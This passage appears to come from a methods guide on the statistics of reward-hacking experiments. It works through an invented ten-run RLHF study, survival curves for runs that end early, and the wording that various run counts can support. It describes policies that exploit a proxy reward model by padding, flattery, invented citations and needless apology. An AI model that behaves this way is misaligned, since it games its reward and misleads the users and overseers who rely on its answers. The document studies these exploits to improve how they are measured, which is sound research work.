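> In each run, we trained a policy from the same checkpoint against the same frozen preference reward model for 300 steps, with no KL penalty. The prompt order, answer sampling and minibatch order changed from run to run. We planned ten runs but started eleven, because a machine failure stopped one at step 35, before any exploit had reached onset. We excluded that run and trained a replacement with new seeds. After two pilot runs, which are not among the ten, we set the rule for exploit classes: two habits count as separate exploits if they would need different repairs. Two people applied the rule without knowing which run an answer came from (κ = 0.84). About 6% of the answers with high proxy and low gold scores fitted no class, and we found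 no common habit in the 100 of these that we read. We sampled 200 answers every ten steps. Onset is the first step at which a class's share is at least 5 percentage points above its share at step 0, in two evaluations in a row. The final exploit is the class with the largest average share over the last three evaluations. We fitted a curve to each run's gold scores and took the peak from the curve.

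| Run | First exploit | Final exploit | Onset (step) | Peak-gold KL (nats) | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Padding | Padding | 110 | 44 | 0.91 |
| 2 | Flattery | Flattery | 160 | 58 | 1.02 |
| 3 | Padding | Padding | 90 | 38 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Flattery | Padding | 120 | 47 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Invented citations | Invented citations | 240 | 71 | 1.10 |
| 6 | Padding | Padding | 80 | 31 | 0.79 |
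| 7 | Flattery | Flattery | 130 | 40 | 0.88 |
| 8 | Needless apology | Needless apology | 290 | Above 90 | 1.14 at the last step |
| 9 | Flattery | Padding | 100 | 34 | 0.81 |
| 10 | Flattery | Flattery | 170 | 52 | 0.97 |

> Padding appeared in 5 of 10 runs (95% interval 19–81%) and was the final exploit in all five. Flattery also appeared in five runs, but padding replaced it in runs 4 and 9. Invented citations and needless apology appeared in one run each. The median peak-gold KL was 45.5 nats (interval 34–71), and single runs peaked from 31 to more than 90 nats. In run 8 the gold score was still rising when the run ended at 90 nats. Resampling the evaluation prompts moved a run's peak by about 3 nats, so most of the spread comes from training. The median onset was step 125 (interval 90–240). This list is probably incomplete. Two exploits appeared only once, which suggests about a 20%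 chance that the next run would show a new one. An exploit that appeared in none of our runs could still appear in up to 26% of runs (95% confidence). These figures apply to 300-step runs of this recipe. We could not detect exploits that the gold model also overrates.

The intervals for the medians extend from the second-lowest run to the second-highest, which gives 97.9% confidence with ten runs. They can include run 8 without assigning it a number, but a mean would require guessing one.

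A bootstrap interval would be less reliable here. Agarwal and colleagues found such intervals accurate from about ten runs, but they pooled 26 Atari games, so ten runs gave them 260 scores. Ten runs in an audit of one recipe give only ten scores. They also recommend publishing the result of every run, and warn that fixing the random seeds doesn't show whether a finding would hold under other seeds.

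### Common faults

Averaging over runs that found different exploits can hide the differences between them. If five policies pad 60% of their answers and five never pad, the average is 30% with a standard error of 10 points, but no policy pads 30% of its answers. Reporting how many runs found the exploit, and then how common it was in those runs, avoids this problem.

Averages can mislead even when every run has the same exploit available. Li and colleagues' ten seeds started with about 13% of accepted answers wrong and ended at 2, 6, 6, 8, 8, 14, 17, 20, 22 and 56%. The mean of 16% suggests that hacking rose, but the median of 11% suggests that it fell. The full list makes it obvious that the seed at 56% causes the disagreement.

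Reporting a standard error as the spread can mislead readers, because the standard error measures uncertainty about the mean and shrinks as runs are added. In the invented study, if run 8 counts as 90 nats, the mean peak-gold KL is 50.5 with a standard error of 5.8. A reader could take "50.5 ± 5.8" to mean that most runs peaked between about 45 and 56 nats, but only two of the ten did. With 100 runs, the standard error would be about 1.8 nats, although the runs would vary just as much.

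The standard deviation, about 18 nats here, describes the spread, but it works badly when runs split into groups. On one of Tanaka and Mahmood's tasks, 30% of runs failed, and all of the failed runs were more than one standard deviation from the mean. With ten runs, the simplest fix is to report all ten values. With many more, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a good summary.

Runs that never exploited belong in the results table, with an entry such as "none by step 300" in the onset column. In Lyu and colleagues' study, a planted exploit took hold in 12 of the 21 hard-problem runs. If they had analysed only those 12, they could still have described which exploit came first, but they would have missed that nearly half the runs stayed clean, and their typical onset would have been too early.

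Plots should show each run through its last checkpoint, because cutting them at a chosen KL can hide overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues ended their reinforcement learning plots at a KL of 150. In the invented study, a cut at 60 nats would hide the peaks of runs 5 and 8, so those runs would look as if they never overoptimised. It would also hide most of the decline in the other runs. If a close-up is necessary, its caption should give the number of runs that continue beyond it, and the full plot should appear elsewhere in the paper.

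Showing only the most striking seed can mislead readers. A plot of only the 56% seed from Li and colleagues would make it look as if reinforcement learning more than quadruples hacking. Selecting the highest score can also reverse a comparison. CURL, an algorithm for Atari games, had looked better than an older one called DER, but its published scores came from a protocol that takes a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above those published for CURL. If a paper has room for only one run, it should show the median run and label it as the median. Sample answers should also come from the median run, because readers will remember a page of gibberish from one policy even if nine others wrote sensibly.

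A study should call its list "the exploits found in ten runs of this recipe" rather than a complete list, and give the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that another run finds a new class. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) trained agents to score goals in the ice hockey game NHL26, using ordinary reinforcement learning with 20 seeds. Nine agents learned to score with snapshots and eleven with backhand shots, all from similar positions. No strategy appeared just once, so the estimate is zero. But repeated runs with one reward function tend to find whatever earns the most reward. A weaker exploit can stay hidden until someone removes the stronger ones, so the paper's own method changes the reward to mask strategies it has already found. Hockey agents are very different from language models, but Lyu and colleagues saw something similar when they blocked an exploit and another soon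 replaced it.

*Reusing a seed count from a different quantity.* A team may observe that gold scores barely vary and then use the same small number of seeds to study peaks or exploits. In the invented study, the standard deviation is 13% of the mean for the gold score at the peak and about 36% for the peak-gold KL. By the approximation in the last section, detecting a 20% difference between two recipes would take about 7 runs of each recipe for the gold score and about 53 for the KL. A study should justify its number of runs separately for each quantity it reports, using earlier runs that measured the same quantity.

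### Runs that end before onset

Leaving out censored runs makes exploitation appear to start earlier than it does. Deng and colleagues instead set the onset of these runs to the last training step, which doesn't affect the median if most runs reached onset, but distorts the mean.

A survival curve handles these runs properly. It plots the estimated share of runs that have not yet started exploiting at each step. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, starts at 100% and multiplies by

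1 − d / r

at every step where an onset occurs. Here d is the number of runs with an onset at that step, and r is the number that were still training without an onset just before it. A run that stops early counts in r until it stops.

For example, suppose a team starts eight runs. Two stop early because machines fail, and two reach step 300 without an onset.

| Step | What happens | Runs still training without an onset, just before | Estimated share not yet exploiting |
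|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Onset | 8 | 87.5% |
| 120 | Onset | 7 | 75% |
| 150 | Machine failure | 6 | 75% |
| 180 | Onset | 5 | 60% |
| 200 | Machine failure | 4 | 60% |
| 240 | Onset | 3 | 40% |
| 300 | Two runs end | 2 | 40% |

The estimated median onset is step 240, where the curve first falls below half. The median of the four observed onsets alone is step 150. The estimate is rough, because the 95% interval for the share of runs still clean at step 300 runs from about 7% to 73%. A plot should mark each censored run on the curve and print below the curve the number of runs remaining.

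The method assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to exploitation. If the team had stopped the two runs because their KL was climbing suspiciously, the curve would understate exploitation.

When several exploits compete, a survival curve for one of them can mislead. In the ten-run study, flattery was the first exploit in five runs, or 50%. Treating each run in which another exploit came first as censored at that step gives a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 71% for flattery. That figure estimates how often flattery would take hold if every other exploit were blocked, assuming that blocking them changed nothing else. To report how often each exploit came first, the study should count the runs, or use a cumulative incidence curve when some runs end early.

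Lyu and colleagues plotted the share of runs with an onset by each step, separately for hard and easy problems, and kept the clean runs in the denominator. All their runs had the same planned length, so the curve is a simple count. They also fitted a Cox model, which estimates how a factor changes the rate of onset among runs that have not yet had one. They analysed each exploit's own rate, which allows for competition between exploits. Doubling an exploit's exposure multiplied its onset rate by about 5, with an interval from about 3 to 17. The interval is wide because there were only 14 onsets in the seeded main runs.

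### What one, three, ten and thirty runs can support

The percentages in this table are 95% bounds on the share of runs with the same recipe and length that would show the exploit.

| Runs | Wording if the exploit appears | Wording if it doesn't | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "This recipe can lead to padding." | "One 300-step run did not lead to padding." | "The reward model's exploit is padding." |
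| 3 | "Padding appeared in all three runs, so it probably appears in at least 29% of runs." | "Padding could still appear in up to 63% of runs." | "Training reliably leads to padding", or "The reward model is robust." |
| 10 | "Padding appeared in 5 of 10 runs (19–81%)." | "Padding could still appear in up to 26% of runs." | "Half of all runs lead to padding", or "We found all the exploits." |
| 30 | "Padding appeared in 15 of 30 runs (31–69%)." | "Padding could still appear in up to 10% of runs." | "Padding cannot occur." |

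A paper with one run can report an onset or a peak only as that run's value. A paper with three runs should list all three values without an interval, because the range from lowest to highest contains the true median only 75% of the time. Ten runs are enough to report a median with an interval.

"Usually" should mean that more than half of all runs show the exploit, and the whole interval should lie above half. That takes six runs out of six, nine out of ten or 21 out of 30, so three out of three isn't enough.

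Ranking exploits takes even more runs. In the ten-run study, padding was the final exploit in five runs and flattery in three, which could easily happen if the two were equally common (p = 0.73). The same proportions in 30 runs, 15 and 9, would still not be significant (p = 0.31). Showing that padding was more common would take about 100 runs, with 50 ending in padding and 30 in flattery. A ten-run study can report the counts without ranking the exploits.

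A study that claims its method prevents exploitation should also show that the policy learned something, which was in doubt for Heath's best run. If it finds no exploits, it should therefore report the policy's gold score or its success rate on the intended task. "No exploit appeared in ten runs, and the gold score rose in all ten" is a much stronger statement than "No exploit appeared in ten runs."
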